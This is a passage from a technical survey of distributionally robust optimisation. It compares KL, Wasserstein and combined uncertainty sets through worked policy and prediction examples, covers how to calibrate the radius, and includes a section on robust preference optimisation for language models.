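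Even where a distance exists, there may be several candidates. Suppose children walk 1 mile in 20 minutes and 2 miles in 40, while those who live 10 miles away take a bus for 30 minutes. Measured in travel time instead of miles, Q is 14 minutes from P and Q′ is 7, so the order of the two countries reverses. A Wasserstein ball gives useful protection if people who are close under the chosen distance are likely substitutes for one another in the target. If the analyst has no view on that, the ball's extra structure is arbitrary, and a divergence ball better reflects what the analyst knows.

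### Divergences that admit new cases

Some f-divergence balls can contain distributions that include cases absent from the source. This is true of total variation balls and, as Kuhn and colleagues show in their classification, of balls based on the reversed chi-square and reversed KL divergences, in which source and target swap places.

With P′ as the source, the total variation distance to P is 0.1 and the reversed KL divergence is 0.139. But total variation and reversed KL balls don't account for where the new cases lie. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 around P′ also contains a country where a tenth of the families live 1,000 miles from school. The worst case in that ball gives the best-off tenth of the population the worst possible outcome, which for the job programme would be earnings of zero. Reversed KL also requires the target to keep every kind of case that the source has. Many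 papers use a restricted version of these balls that requires absolute continuity anyway, so it's worth checking which version a method implements.

Wasserstein balls can also include cases absent from the training data, but *3D-Learning* (2026) notes that some methods for them rely on convex objectives, which deep learning typically lacks. The paper uses diffusion models to parameterize the uncertainty set rather than defining it as a ball in the space of all distributions.

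### Two policies under every set

This example shows how much the choice of set can matter. Context A makes up 80% of the source distribution and context B makes up 20%, and outcomes are normally distributed. Policy 1 treats no one. Its mean outcomes are 1.0 in A and 0.8 in B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Policy 2 treats everyone. Its mean outcomes are 1.4 in A and 0.1 in B, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, treatment helps people in A and hurts people in B, and it makes outcomes more variable. The radii are in brackets.

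| Uncertainty set | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source value) | 0.960 | 1.140 | 2 |
| Wasserstein outcomes (0.1) | 0.860 | 1.040 | 2 |
| KL outcomes (0.1) | 0.736 | 0.693 | 1 |
| KL contexts (0.1) | 0.921 | 0.886 | 1 |
| KL contexts (0.1) and KL outcomes (0.1) | 0.697 | 0.439 | 1 |
| Joint KL ball (0.2) | 0.640 | 0.417 | 1 |
| KL contexts (0.1) and Wasserstein outcomes (0.1) | 0.821 | 0.786 | 1 |
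| Wasserstein contexts (0.1), A and B 1 apart | 0.940 | 1.010 | 2 |
| Wasserstein contexts (0.1), A and B 0.5 apart | 0.920 | 0.880 | 1 |
| Joint Wasserstein ball (0.2) | 0.760 | 0.940 | 2 |

The Wasserstein budget for outcomes lowers both values by 0.1, so policy 2 keeps its lead of 0.18 at this and every other radius.

A KL budget for outcomes reverses the ranking because policy 2's outcomes are noisier. It lowers each mean by √0.2 ≈ 0.447 standard deviations, which is 0.224 for policy 1 and 0.447 for policy 2. The difference between these reductions is larger than policy 2's lead, and the ranking changes once the radius exceeds about 0.065. Whether this is sensible depends on what causes the noise. If it reflects unrecorded differences between people, a different mix of people could well lower the noisier policy's mean more. If it is measurement error, a different mix gives no reason to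 expect a larger drop for that policy.

The KL budget for contexts reverses the ranking of the policies because the worst-case shift raises B's share of the population from 20% to 39.5%. People in B do much worse than people in A under policy 2, while the two groups have similar outcomes under policy 1. The policies tie when B makes up 36.4% of the population, which requires a radius of about 0.072. Noise does not affect this reversal because responses stay fixed.

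With both KL budgets, policy 1 gains from both effects and leads by 0.258. The joint ball of radius 0.2 contains every population that these budgets allow and many others, so both values are lower still. The worst case also splits the joint radius between covariate and concept shift differently for each policy. Differences between A and B account for only 2.5% of the variance of outcomes under policy 1, so its worst case is almost entirely a concept shift. They account for 21% under policy 2, so its worst case includes a sizeable change in the mix of people.

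Kido proposed combining a KL uncertainty set for contexts with a Wasserstein set for outcomes. Both values are then 0.1 lower than in the contexts-only row, and Policy 1 is better for the same reason as in that row.

For the Wasserstein balls around contexts, a person whom nature moves to B gets the outcome typical of B, as in the method of Shen and colleagues, but moves are measured here by distance rather than squared distance. If A and B are 1 apart, a radius of 0.1 lets nature move a tenth of the population, B grows to 30%, and policy 2 stays ahead. If they are 0.5 apart, B grows to 40% and policy 1 wins. The ranking changes at a distance of about 0.61, so it depends on the units the analyst chose for X.

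Neither policy has a treatment boundary that people could cross, so in the joint Wasserstein ball of Adjaho and Christensen, the worst-case value of each falls by exactly the radius and their ranking stays the same.

A radius of 0.1 means something different for each measure, so the rows don't compare equally large shifts. A fall of 0.1 in everybody's outcome lies on the edge of the Wasserstein outcome ball under both policies, but its KL divergence is 0.02 under policy 1 and 0.005 under policy 2, well inside the KL ball. The robust values therefore can't be used to rank the sets by how cautious they are, but the cause of each reversal does carry over to other radii.

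These reversals also depend on comparing only two policies. A third policy, which treats only the people in A, has a source value of 1.28 and has a higher value than the other two in every row except perhaps the last. For instance, its value is 0.804 under the two KL budgets and 0.690 under the joint KL ball. In the joint Wasserstein ball, its value depends on how far people in A are from the treatment boundary and how much their individual effects vary.

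### Prediction and the cost of changing a label

For prediction, the records are pairs of an input x and a label y, and a Wasserstein ball needs a cost for changing each. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses the common form

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

so changing a label costs κ, whatever the two labels are. If κ is infinite, only the inputs can move. If it is finite, nature can also relabel examples.

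A two-class linear classifier with the logistic loss illustrates the effect of κ. If the units are chosen so that an example's score equals its distance from the decision boundary, a correctly classified example with score m has a loss of log(1 + e^{−m}). Changing its label raises this loss by exactly m, while moving its input by a distance t raises it by at most t. When m exceeds κ, relabelling therefore raises the loss more per unit of budget than moving the input does, so the examples at risk of relabelling are those the classifier is most confident about.

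Suppose half the examples lie at distance 1 from the boundary and half at distance 3, all on the correct side. The average loss is 0.181. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.281 for every κ of 3 or more, including infinite κ. At κ = 2, the radius allows relabeling 5% of the examples, and relabeling those at distance 3 raises the loss to 0.331. At κ = 0.5, it allows relabeling 20%, and the loss rises to 0.781.

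Even when κ is infinite, the ball allows concept shift as well as covariate shift, because each example keeps its label when its input moves. For example, an image labelled "cat" can move in among the dog images and keep its label. The share of each label stays fixed, but the distribution of labels given the input can change. The same happens in the joint Wasserstein ball for policies, where people keep their outcomes when their covariates move. An infinite cost on X, by contrast, limits the ball to concept shift.

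If source examples with the same input have different labels, a distribution in the KL ball can give more weight to the minority label. But if they all have the same label, no finite radius allows a different one. Unlike a Wasserstein ball with a finite κ, a KL ball therefore offers no protection against a new labelling rule in clear-cut cases, such as when a moderation team starts to ban something it had always allowed.

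### Preference data for language models

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use both kinds of ball to train language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. It trains the model to make the preferred response more likely, relative to a fixed reference model. With a₁ the preferred response and a₂ the other, the loss for one pair is

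$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_1\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_2\mid s)},$$

where s is the prompt and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near the reference. This is the logistic loss again, with βh as the score. Xu and colleagues draw a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels, so on paper everything may shift. The shift that motivates them is one in preferences, when users in another region or a later year would choose differently between the same two responses.

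Robust training with a KL ball makes the model less committed on contested questions. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer one response to another. Ordinary DPO, with enough data and a flexible model, fits this share and gives a score of log 4 ≈ 1.39. With a KL radius of 0.105, the share could be as low as 60% in the target, and the robust solution fits that share instead, giving a score of 0.41. At a radius of 0.223, the share could be one half, and the robust model has no preference beyond the reference model's. This should help when preferences change and do some harm when they don't.

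Xu and colleagues' algorithms approximate these max-min problems. The KL version weights each pair in proportion to e^{ℓ/τ}, with a fixed temperature τ in place of a fixed radius. At τ = 0.005, one of the settings in the experiments, a pair whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight, so a few hard pairs can dominate a training step. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. This penalty is justified for an order-2 ball whose radius shrinks like 1/√n. Such a ball suits sampling error, but a change in preferences does not shrink as the dataset grows. A gradient also describes small movements in the data better than it describes the reversal of a preference.

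For a simple class of models, they prove that the robust parameters converge at a rate of n^{−1/4} with either ball, compared with n^{−1/2} for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

The cleanest test uses GPT-2 and a reward that mixes anger and fear. The training labels come from a mixture that mostly rewards fear, and the evaluation shifts the mixture towards anger. Ordinary DPO does best near the training mixture but degrades as the mixture changes, while both robust versions stay stable and overtake it. The change in mixture is a concept shift that a KL ball can contain, because the labels are sampled from a choice model in which either response can win any comparison.

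Another experiment trains a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of objectives from a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scores it on five objectives, including some not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five in each of three training settings. In one setting, however, two of the five objectives had produced the training labels, so part of the advantage probably comes from better training in general, as in several of the policy-learning experiments.

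The last experiment scores models from the Llama 3 family on a public leaderboard. The table shows results for three of the six tests. On the other three, the methods differ by at most 0.04.

| Model | Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion parameters | KL | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 3 billion parameters | Wasserstein | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
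| 8 billion parameters | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion parameters | KL, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 8 billion parameters | KL, τ = 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The KL version does much better on instruction following and mathematics, and worse on multistep reasoning at the larger size. Xu and colleagues did not run the Wasserstein version on the larger model because of the computation it requires. These scores are hard to read as evidence about preference shift, because the leaderboard tests have right answers and don't measure which response a different group of users would prefer. The training pairs also consist of the best and worst of ten responses according to a reward model, so the label is never in doubt, and a KL ball around such data contains no population with reversed preferences. The gains are real, but they must come from something other than robustness to preference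 shift.

### Sets that reweight and move

Real shifts often involve both operations, so several researchers have built uncertainty sets that allow both. Kido's pair of budgets is the simplest version for policies.

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) puts reweighting cases and moving them in one framework. It attaches a non-negative weight to each case as an extra coordinate and applies optimal transport to the enlarged space. Transport can then reweight a case by changing the extra coordinate, or move it by changing the others. Finding the worst case over an f-divergence ball becomes a transport problem with additional constraints on the weights.

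*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) instead measures the gap between two distributions by a weighted combination of Wasserstein distance and KL divergence, to stop rare extremes from dominating the worst case. Raising the probability of a disaster from 0.1% to 2% produces the same Wasserstein distance as raising the probability of a common event from 50% to 51.9%, if the mass travels equally far. It produces more than fifty times as much KL divergence, so the KL term discourages it. However, any positive weight on KL restores absolute continuity, so the set excludes the new values that a Wasserstein ball would allow. The Sinkhorn distance also combines Wasserstein distance and KL divergence, but it applies the KL term to the plan for moving mass, not to the resulting population. Its main purpose is to avoid worst cases that concentrate on a few points.

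*Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026) starts from the contamination model in robust statistics, where a small share of the data comes from an unknown distribution, and restricts that distribution to a Wasserstein ball. In the job programme, suppose the trial provides no information about 10% of the target population, and the other 90% have mean earnings of 18.2. Without the restriction, everyone in the 10% could earn nothing, so the guarantee would be 16.4. If their earnings distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of 5 from the trial's, the guarantee rises to 17.7. This seems a natural model for a target that mostly resembles the source but includes a new group, such as recent arrivals.

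*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) builds an uncertainty set from several component sets, each with its own reference distribution and radius. The components can be Wasserstein balls, f-divergence balls or sets of distributions with given moments. An analyst with two trials and some published averages could choose a suitable type of set for each source of evidence.

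### Matching the set to the shift

The following table matches common reasons for a shift to the uncertainty sets that cover them, provided the radius is large enough. Someone who expects several of these shifts at once can combine budgets, but each added budget lowers the guarantee.

| Expected change in the target | Suitable set | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Different shares of recorded groups, same responses | f-divergence budget for contexts | No protection against groups absent from the source |
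| Different shares of unrecorded types, such as motivated people | KL budget for outcomes given context | Can't produce outcomes outside the source range; allows larger changes where outcomes are noisier |
| Changes in both shares, in unknown proportion | Joint KL ball | Can't use knowledge that one of the shares is stable; never changes the ranking for binary outcomes |
| Higher or lower outcomes for similar people, including new levels | Wasserstein budget for outcomes | Equal budgets for all actions leave the ranking as it was, unless outcomes hit a floor |
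| Different shares of recorded groups and new outcome levels | f-divergence for contexts, Wasserstein for outcomes | Still needs every group to occur in the source |
| Contexts between or just beyond those in the source | Wasserstein budget for contexts | Needs a meaningful distance and a way to predict outcomes in the new contexts |
| Same people with the same prospects, recorded differently | Joint Wasserstein ball | Depends on individual effects, which no trial identifies |
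| A small new group about which little is known | Total variation ball or limited contamination | Total variation lets the new group have the worst possible outcomes |
| Altered inputs with unchanged labels | Wasserstein ball with an infinite label cost | Keeps the share of each label fixed |
| A new labelling rule or changed preferences | Wasserstein ball with a finite label cost | Mostly relabels the examples on which the model is most confident |

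## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

The examples so far took the radius as given, but in practice the analyst must choose it. Source data can't determine the radius, because they contain no information about how far another population is from the source. In the job programme with a known mix of people, a Wasserstein radius of zero is enough if the adopting state has the warehouse jobs, and a radius of $4,000 is needed if it doesn't, yet the trial records are the same in both cases. Computing Kido's ideal radius, the largest distance between source and target outcomes in any context, requires target outcomes, which the government lacks. Cross-validation within the trial can only show which radius best prevents overfitting, because the held-out records come from the same population as the rest.

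The sample size determines the radius needed to cover sampling error. By the small-radius formula, the worst-case mean over a KL ball of radius δ around the sample is about √(2δ) standard deviations below the sample mean. For a sample of n records, setting δ = 1.35/n makes that drop about 1.645 standard errors, so the worst case is roughly the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The radius is then 0.00135 for 1,000 records and 0.0000135 for 100,000. The radius needed to cover a shift doesn't shrink as the sample grows, since the divergence between the 80/20 and 50/50 mixes of unemployed residents is 0.223 however many people take part in the trial.

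Calibrating the size of the uncertainty set requires outside information, such as differences between other populations, trends over time, or untreated outcomes in the target. It also requires assuming that the target differs from the source in a way similar to the differences seen in that information.

### A KL radius from differences between cities

Blanchet and colleagues estimate a radius for the Michigan voting study from the cities in the training data. They treat a random fifth of the cities as the target and the rest as the source. They then estimate the two parts of the KL divergence, one for contexts and one for outcomes given contexts, and add them.

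For the context part, they sort voters by sex, five groups of birth years and four groups of household sizes, which gives 40 kinds of voter. Turnout in six past elections gives a second classification, with 64 kinds. They compute one divergence for each classification and add the two, because they consider demographics and voting history only weakly correlated. For the outcome part, they fit one logistic regression of turnout in each group of cities, compute the divergence between the two predictions for each voter, and average it over the smaller group. In 100 random splits, about 90% of the estimates are below 0.2.

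The estimate of 0.2 is probably too small for a single new city, because pooling twenty cities averages out much of the difference between them. If cities were equally large and varied independently, a single city's expected divergence would be about sixteen times that of a twenty-city pool, as long as the divergences are small. Uneven city sizes reduce this factor. The published regression formula also has no term for the letter a voter received, so the estimate mostly misses differences in how voters respond to letters, which matter most for choosing a policy.

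The grouping was necessary because KL divergence is hard to estimate with detailed contexts. A single voter born in a year that doesn't occur among the source voters makes the raw estimate infinite. With nine features, such gaps are almost certain. Grouping removes them, but it can lower the true divergence and never raise it, so the radius depends partly on how coarse the groups are.

Sampling noise, by contrast, inflates the estimate. With k groups, a target sample of m people, and no shift, the estimated divergence averages about (k − 1)/(2m). For the two voter classifications together, this is only 0.001 with 36,000 voters but can reach roughly 0.5 with 100. The divergence measured for one small town may therefore be mostly noise. Wasserstein distance between samples is always finite, which avoids the first problem, but its estimates converge slowly when there are many covariates.

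The two parts of the estimate could also serve as separate budgets. However, the outcome part is an average over voters, and the outcome budget of Mu and colleagues must hold in every context. An average of 0.02 could come from a divergence of 0.2 for a tenth of the voters and none for the rest.

### Wasserstein radii in the units of the outcome

A Wasserstein radius is easier to discuss with a policymaker because it limits familiar quantities. Adjaho and Christensen prove that if outcomes are unbounded above and below, the radius ε equals the largest possible difference in average treatment effect between the source and any population in the ball. It also equals the largest possible difference in the average untreated outcome. Both results hold whether outcomes shift alone or together with contexts.

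They use the second result to choose a radius for the Kenyan business training programme. Firms that received no training earned an average of 1,467 shillings one year after the programme and 1,493 three years after, a drift of about 13 shillings a year. A policymaker who acts on the trial four years later should therefore expect a drift of about 50 shillings, slightly less than a third of the programme's estimated effect of 157 shillings.

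A change in an average gives only a lower bound on the distance. Suppose the adopting state in the job programme example knows that its unemployed residents earn 14 thousand dollars on average without the programme, against 17.6 in the trial. Adjaho and Christensen, citing Gechter, note that this situation is common and suggest calibrating ε from the difference, which gives a radius of 3.6. But if the whole difference comes from the 50/50 mix of people, the target is 6.2 away and lies outside the ball. The guarantee still holds here, because the rule that admits people from 12 months out of work has a robust value of 13.6 at radius 3.6 and yields 15.5 in the target. A target in the ball is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, so a radius that is too small doesn't always do harm, though the analyst can't count on that.

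Kido's radius δ limits how far mean outcomes and treatment effects can move within each context. The government can therefore start with a δ based on how much earnings might differ between similar people in the two states. In the Arkansas and San Diego trials, the estimated treatment effects for the same context differ by up to $4,618, so if the estimates were exact, δ would have to be at least that large. But this figure is a maximum over more than a thousand noisy predictions, so it probably exaggerates the true gap. Calculating it also requires outcomes from Arkansas that a real policymaker wouldn't have.

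### How large the two shifts are in practice

An analyst who sets separate budgets needs to know how large covariate and concept shifts tend to be. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for attributing a prediction model's loss of accuracy to each. In their example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The obstacle to explaining such a drop is that one can compare responses only for kinds of people who occur in both states. Their method therefore uses a shared mix of contexts, S, with a density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both populations have many people. With R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the average loss in context x in source and target, the change in loss is

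$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

To estimate this, the analyst trains a classifier to tell source contexts from target contexts and gives the most weight to people the classifier can't confidently assign to either. If the concept term is large, collecting new outcomes in the target or recording more covariates may help. If the last term is large, the model does badly on people who were rare or absent in the source, and surveying those groups would help.

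The same arithmetic applies to policy values. When the mix changes to 50/50 and the warehouse jobs are missing, the value of admitting only the long-term unemployed falls from 18.2 to 13.5. With a shared mix of 68/32, the method attributes 3.4 of the loss to covariate shift and 1.3 to concept shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler decomposition, which measures the change in responses on the target's own mix and attributes 2.7 to covariate shift and 2.0 to concept shift. The share attributed to each shift therefore depends on the decomposition as well as the populations. The 2025 framework then looks for subgroups where performance falls sharply, using a minimum group size and a minimum drop that a domain expert sets in advance. This helps when a budget has to hold in every context, because an average can hide a large change in a small group.

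These methods measure how much a shift harms one model or policy, whereas a radius limits how large the shift can be. A large change in the mix of people does no harm if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, come closer to measuring the shifts themselves. They use 680 studies at 65 sites from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. The organisers of one project invited laboratories where they expected the original results to hold, while laboratories volunteered for the other. Jin and colleagues take each site in turn as the source and another as the target, then use the source data and the target's covariates (age, gender, education, income and political ideology) to construct an interval that should contain the target's estimate.

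Intervals that assume no shift miss the target's estimate too often, even though the laboratories followed the same procedure as closely as they could. Correcting for the measured covariate shift doesn't fix this. Jin and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues' analysis of welfare-to-work experiments, where covariate differences explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. For a programme like the one in the running example, a method that covers only covariate shift would therefore miss most of the discrepancy between sites.

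They also find, more surprisingly, that the concept shift is often smaller than the covariate shift once both are on a standardised scale. This can be consistent with the 10% figure because recorded covariates often explain little of the variance in outcomes, so even a large change in them may barely move the average. By the earlier formula for normal outcomes, equal budgets lower the worst-case mean in proportion to the standard deviation of outcomes between contexts for covariate shift and within contexts for concept shift. If the covariates explain 5% of the variance, the drop from covariate shift is therefore less than a quarter of the drop from concept shift.

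The result suggests a rule for setting the concept-shift budget δ_Y, which is the hardest budget to choose. An analyst with contexts from the target can measure the covariate shift and use it as an upper bound on the concept shift. In the replication data, intervals built with this rule contain the target's estimate often enough and are much shorter than worst-case intervals. The worst-case intervals also have valid coverage, but only when the analyst calibrates them with data that wouldn't normally be available. The rule is only a heuristic for setting δ_Y because the standardised measures of shift aren't KL divergences.

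Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small random influences make the populations differ, in no particular direction. They warn against applying the model where, for instance, one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. A new state with a different labour market may well be such a case, because the missing warehouse jobs are a single large change whose size could not be estimated from the residents' ages or work histories.

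### The break-even radius

Instead of choosing a radius, the analyst can report the smallest one at which a conclusion fails, and leave readers to judge whether a shift of that size is likely. For a joint KL ball, the break-even radius follows directly from the dual. The robust value is at least c exactly when some multiplier α makes the dual expression at least c. Rearranging that condition for δ, with λ = 1/α, gives

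$$\delta^*(c)=-\log\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb E_P\big[e^{-\lambda\,(Y(\pi(X))-c)}\big],$$

provided that c lies between the lowest possible outcome and the policy's source value. If half the people find a job under a policy and the government requires at least 40%, the break-even radius is 0.0201.

Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, develops this idea for average treatment effects when only contexts shift. The treatment effect given X replaces the outcome in the formula. In the job programme trial, admitting everyone lowers average earnings by $200. The effect reaches zero when the share of long-term unemployed people rises from 20% to 25%, a divergence of only 0.007, so a reader would be right to distrust the trial's negative average.

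Spini's application is the 2008 Oregon health insurance experiment, in which a lottery gave low-income adults the option to enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance programme. The covariates are six yes-or-no characteristics, including age over 50, education beyond high school, and smoking as a stand-in for poor health. The table shows how far their distribution would have to move to bring each average effect to zero.

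| Outcome | Estimated effect | Break-even radius | Standard error of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits | 0.062 | 0.424 | 0.152 |
| Out-of-pocket expenses | −0.058 | 0.327 | 0.102 |
| Mammograms | 0.057 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| Prescriptions | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| Emergency room visits | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

The effects on out-of-pocket expenses and mammograms are almost equal in size, but the break-even radius for mammograms is about half as large. For small shifts, the radius is roughly the squared average effect divided by twice the variance of effects across contexts, so the effect on mammograms must vary more.

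To judge whether 0.327 is large, Spini uses census data to find people in each state who would probably have qualified for the lottery, and compares them with the participants. The divergence is 0.127 for Oregon, 0.184 for Texas, 0.360 for California and 1.61 for Vermont. Twenty-four states, including Oregon, are below 0.327. But the census doesn't record smoking, and by the chain rule, adding a covariate can't reduce the divergence. If including smoking raised each state's divergence by 20%, 19 states would remain below 0.327, and if it doubled the divergence, only Oregon, Washington and Colorado would.

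Accounting for the standard errors also shortens the list. Spini recommends focusing on a lower confidence bound for the radius, since overestimating it overstates robustness. At 95% confidence, the bound for out-of-pocket expenses is about 0.16, and the same three states remain below it even if smoking adds nothing. With three states rather than 24, the result looks much less portable. The effect wouldn't necessarily vanish in a state above the threshold, because the state's population may differ from the participants in a harmless direction.

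Spini also translates divergences into sample sizes. In simulations, detecting a difference between a state's eligible population and the participants with 80% power takes a sample of 116 people in Oregon, 53 in Michigan (a divergence of 0.246) and 41 in California (0.366). A shift of 0.327 should therefore be detectable in a sample of around 45 people. A state government could cheaply collect the covariates of that many residents before it adopts the programme.

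Jeong and Namkoong express the break-even point as a share of the source population, the smallest share for which a finding still holds in every subpopulation at least that large. In a 2009 national survey with 82,993 observations, Medicaid enrolment had a clearly positive average effect on doctor visits, but the worst-case effect among subpopulations that make up 80% of the sample was not statistically significant. In later years the average effect also lost significance. By contrast, describing public spending as "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" made Americans more likely to call it excessive, and this effect stayed significant down to subpopulations of 20%.

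If a population is restricted to a share a of its members, its KL divergence from the original population is log(1/a), so keeping 80% gives 0.22 and keeping 20% gives 1.61. An effect can lose significance in a smaller subpopulation without being zero, because there are fewer data.

For Wasserstein balls, the break-even radius sometimes follows directly from the formula for the robust gain. Training every Kenyan firm has a robust gain of 157 − ε shillings over training none, so it breaks even at a radius of 157. The source-optimal policy breaks even at about 70 under matched ranks. The calibrated radius of 50 is below both.

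A break-even radius doesn't require knowing the size of the shift, but it accounts only for the kinds of shift that the uncertainty set allows. Spini's measure assumes that responses don't change, and evidence from replications suggests they usually do. A large value shows that a different mix of recorded characteristics is unlikely to overturn the finding, but a different health system still could.

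### Radii that are too small or too large

If the radius is too small, the target may lie outside the set and the guarantee can fail. With a joint KL radius of 0.1, the policy of admitting only the long-term unemployed has a robust value of 16.4, but it yields 15.5 in a target with a 50/50 mix. The analyst has then given the government a false lower bound on earnings, which is arguably worse than giving no guarantee.

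If the radius is too large, the guarantee still holds but no longer helps to choose between policies. At a joint KL radius of log 5 ≈ 1.61 or more, the worst-case distribution can give everyone the lowest outcome that occurs under a policy. Admitting everyone and admitting only the long-term unemployed then both have a robust value of 11, although the second policy is better by 0.8 in the trial and no worse for anybody. At much smaller radii, the variance penalty can already outweigh differences in mean outcome. Blanchet and colleagues warn that if δ is too large, the method always chooses the action with the least variable outcomes, which in their voting study means sending almost no letters. With other sets, a large radius favours treating everyone or no one, or leads to ignoring people with low expected earnings.

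The effect of an error in the radius depends on the uncertainty set. Doubling the radius increases the worst-case loss by only about 41% for a small KL ball, but by 100% for a Wasserstein ball around outcomes.

Because no calibration is precise, Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of δ more a managerial decision than a scientific procedure. They suggest treating the fall in the best robust value as an insurance premium and choosing the largest δ that keeps it within a budget. If the government in the job programme example accepts a guarantee $1,000 below the source value, the rule gives a joint KL radius of 0.034. The rule makes the decision maker's caution explicit, but it sets δ using only the source data and the budget, so it can't establish whether a radius of 0.034 is large enough to include the neighbouring state's distribution.

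It is often more useful to calculate the radius at which the best policy changes. Suppose the law allows only admitting everyone or admitting no one, and only the mix of people may shift. Admitting everyone then has the higher robust value at every context radius above 0.007, so the government doesn't need to choose between a radius of 0.05 and one of 0.5. It only has to judge whether the long-term unemployed could plausibly make up more than a quarter of its residents, which it can do from its own records.

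## What the robust policy value tells a decision maker

Once the analyst has chosen an uncertainty set and a radius, the decision maker receives one number for each policy. Its meaning is conditional. If the target population Q lies in the set, then

$$V(\pi;Q)\ \ge\ \inf_{Q'\in\mathcal U(\delta)}V(\pi;Q').$$

This inequality holds for every policy, not only the one with the highest robust value. Kido points out that the best policy for the target would do at least as well as the robust one, but nobody can find it without target outcomes. The inequality concerns a population average, so some groups may do much worse than the robust value. It also requires that the trial correctly identify the source distribution, because otherwise the ball is centred on the wrong distribution.

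Suppose the law allows only two policies and only the mix of people may shift. With a KL radius of 0.223 for contexts, the share of long-term unemployed people can be anything from zero to one half. Average earnings, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| Policy | No long-term unemployed | 20%, as in the source | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 19.0 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Admit no one | 20.0 | 17.6 | 14.0 |

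The robust values are 15.0 and 14.0. The value of 15.0 is not a forecast, because a forecast would need a probability for each possible mix and the uncertainty set doesn't assign any. At a share of 30%, for instance, admitting everyone would yield 16.6.

The robust value is also not an endpoint of a confidence interval. It has no confidence level, and it would still be 15.0 if the trial had a million people.

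It also doesn't imply that admitting everyone is best in the target. Admitting no one is better whenever the long-term unemployed make up less than a quarter of residents, as they do in the source. To certify that one policy beats another throughout the set, the analyst would have to find the lowest value of the difference between them, which here is −1.

### Sampling error comes on top

The analyst has only an estimate of the robust value. In the earlier example with a success rate of one half and a joint KL radius of 0.1, the robust value is 0.280, and a trial of 1,000 people estimates it with a standard error of about 0.021. If the estimate equals 0.280, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 0.246, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 24.6% of people would find a job in every population in the ball. With 100,000 participants the bound rises to 0.277,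 and more source data can't raise it above 0.280. The 95% accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that the radius is too small.

This standard error comes from the central limit theorem of Blanchet and colleagues, which applies to a policy fixed in advance. If the same records are used to pick and evaluate the policy, the estimate will tend to be too high, because the search tends to pick policies whose values are overestimated. Among 20 policies that all have a true robust value of 0.280 and independent errors of this size, the highest estimate would average about 0.319. Real candidate policies treat many people alike, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but not zero. The simple remedy is to learn the policy on one part of the data and estimate its robust value on another. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) develops confidence statements for the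 optimal value under a related criterion, the average outcome of the worst-off share α of people.

### How to read the number in each set

For a joint KL ball, the robust value is the risk measure that finance calls the entropic value at risk, with the sign reversed because finance counts losses. It summarises the distribution of outcomes in the source. A radius of δ corresponds to a tail share of e^{−δ}, and at most that share of people in the source have outcomes below the robust value. This bound is informative for large radii. At δ = 3, it implies that at least 95% of people have outcomes at or above the robust value, but at δ = 0.223 it implies this for only 20%.

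The robust value is also never above the average outcome of the worst-off e^{−δ} share of the population, which is 80% at δ = 0.223. In the trial where 80% of people earn 20 and 20% earn 11, the worst-off 80% earn 17.75 on average, and the robust value is 15.5. The bound holds because the average of the worst-off 80% is the lowest average over all populations in which no case gets more than 1.25 times its source weight. The KL ball contains all of those populations, so its worst case must be at least as low.

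Reading the robust value as a measure of risk requires no target population. A government that dislikes large differences in earnings could maximise that value for its own residents, even if it were certain that nothing would shift. But this reading alone does not support the claim about other states, which still depends on the radius.

For a Wasserstein ball around outcomes, the robust value is the source value (reweighted if the target's mix is known) minus a constant, which is best read as a safety margin. The margin matters when the alternative has a more certain result. With a 50/50 mix and a radius of 4, admitting the long-term unemployed is expected to yield 15.5 if responses carry over, but its robust value is 11.5. If the state could instead use a subsidy known to bring average earnings to 12, the subsidy would have the better guarantee.

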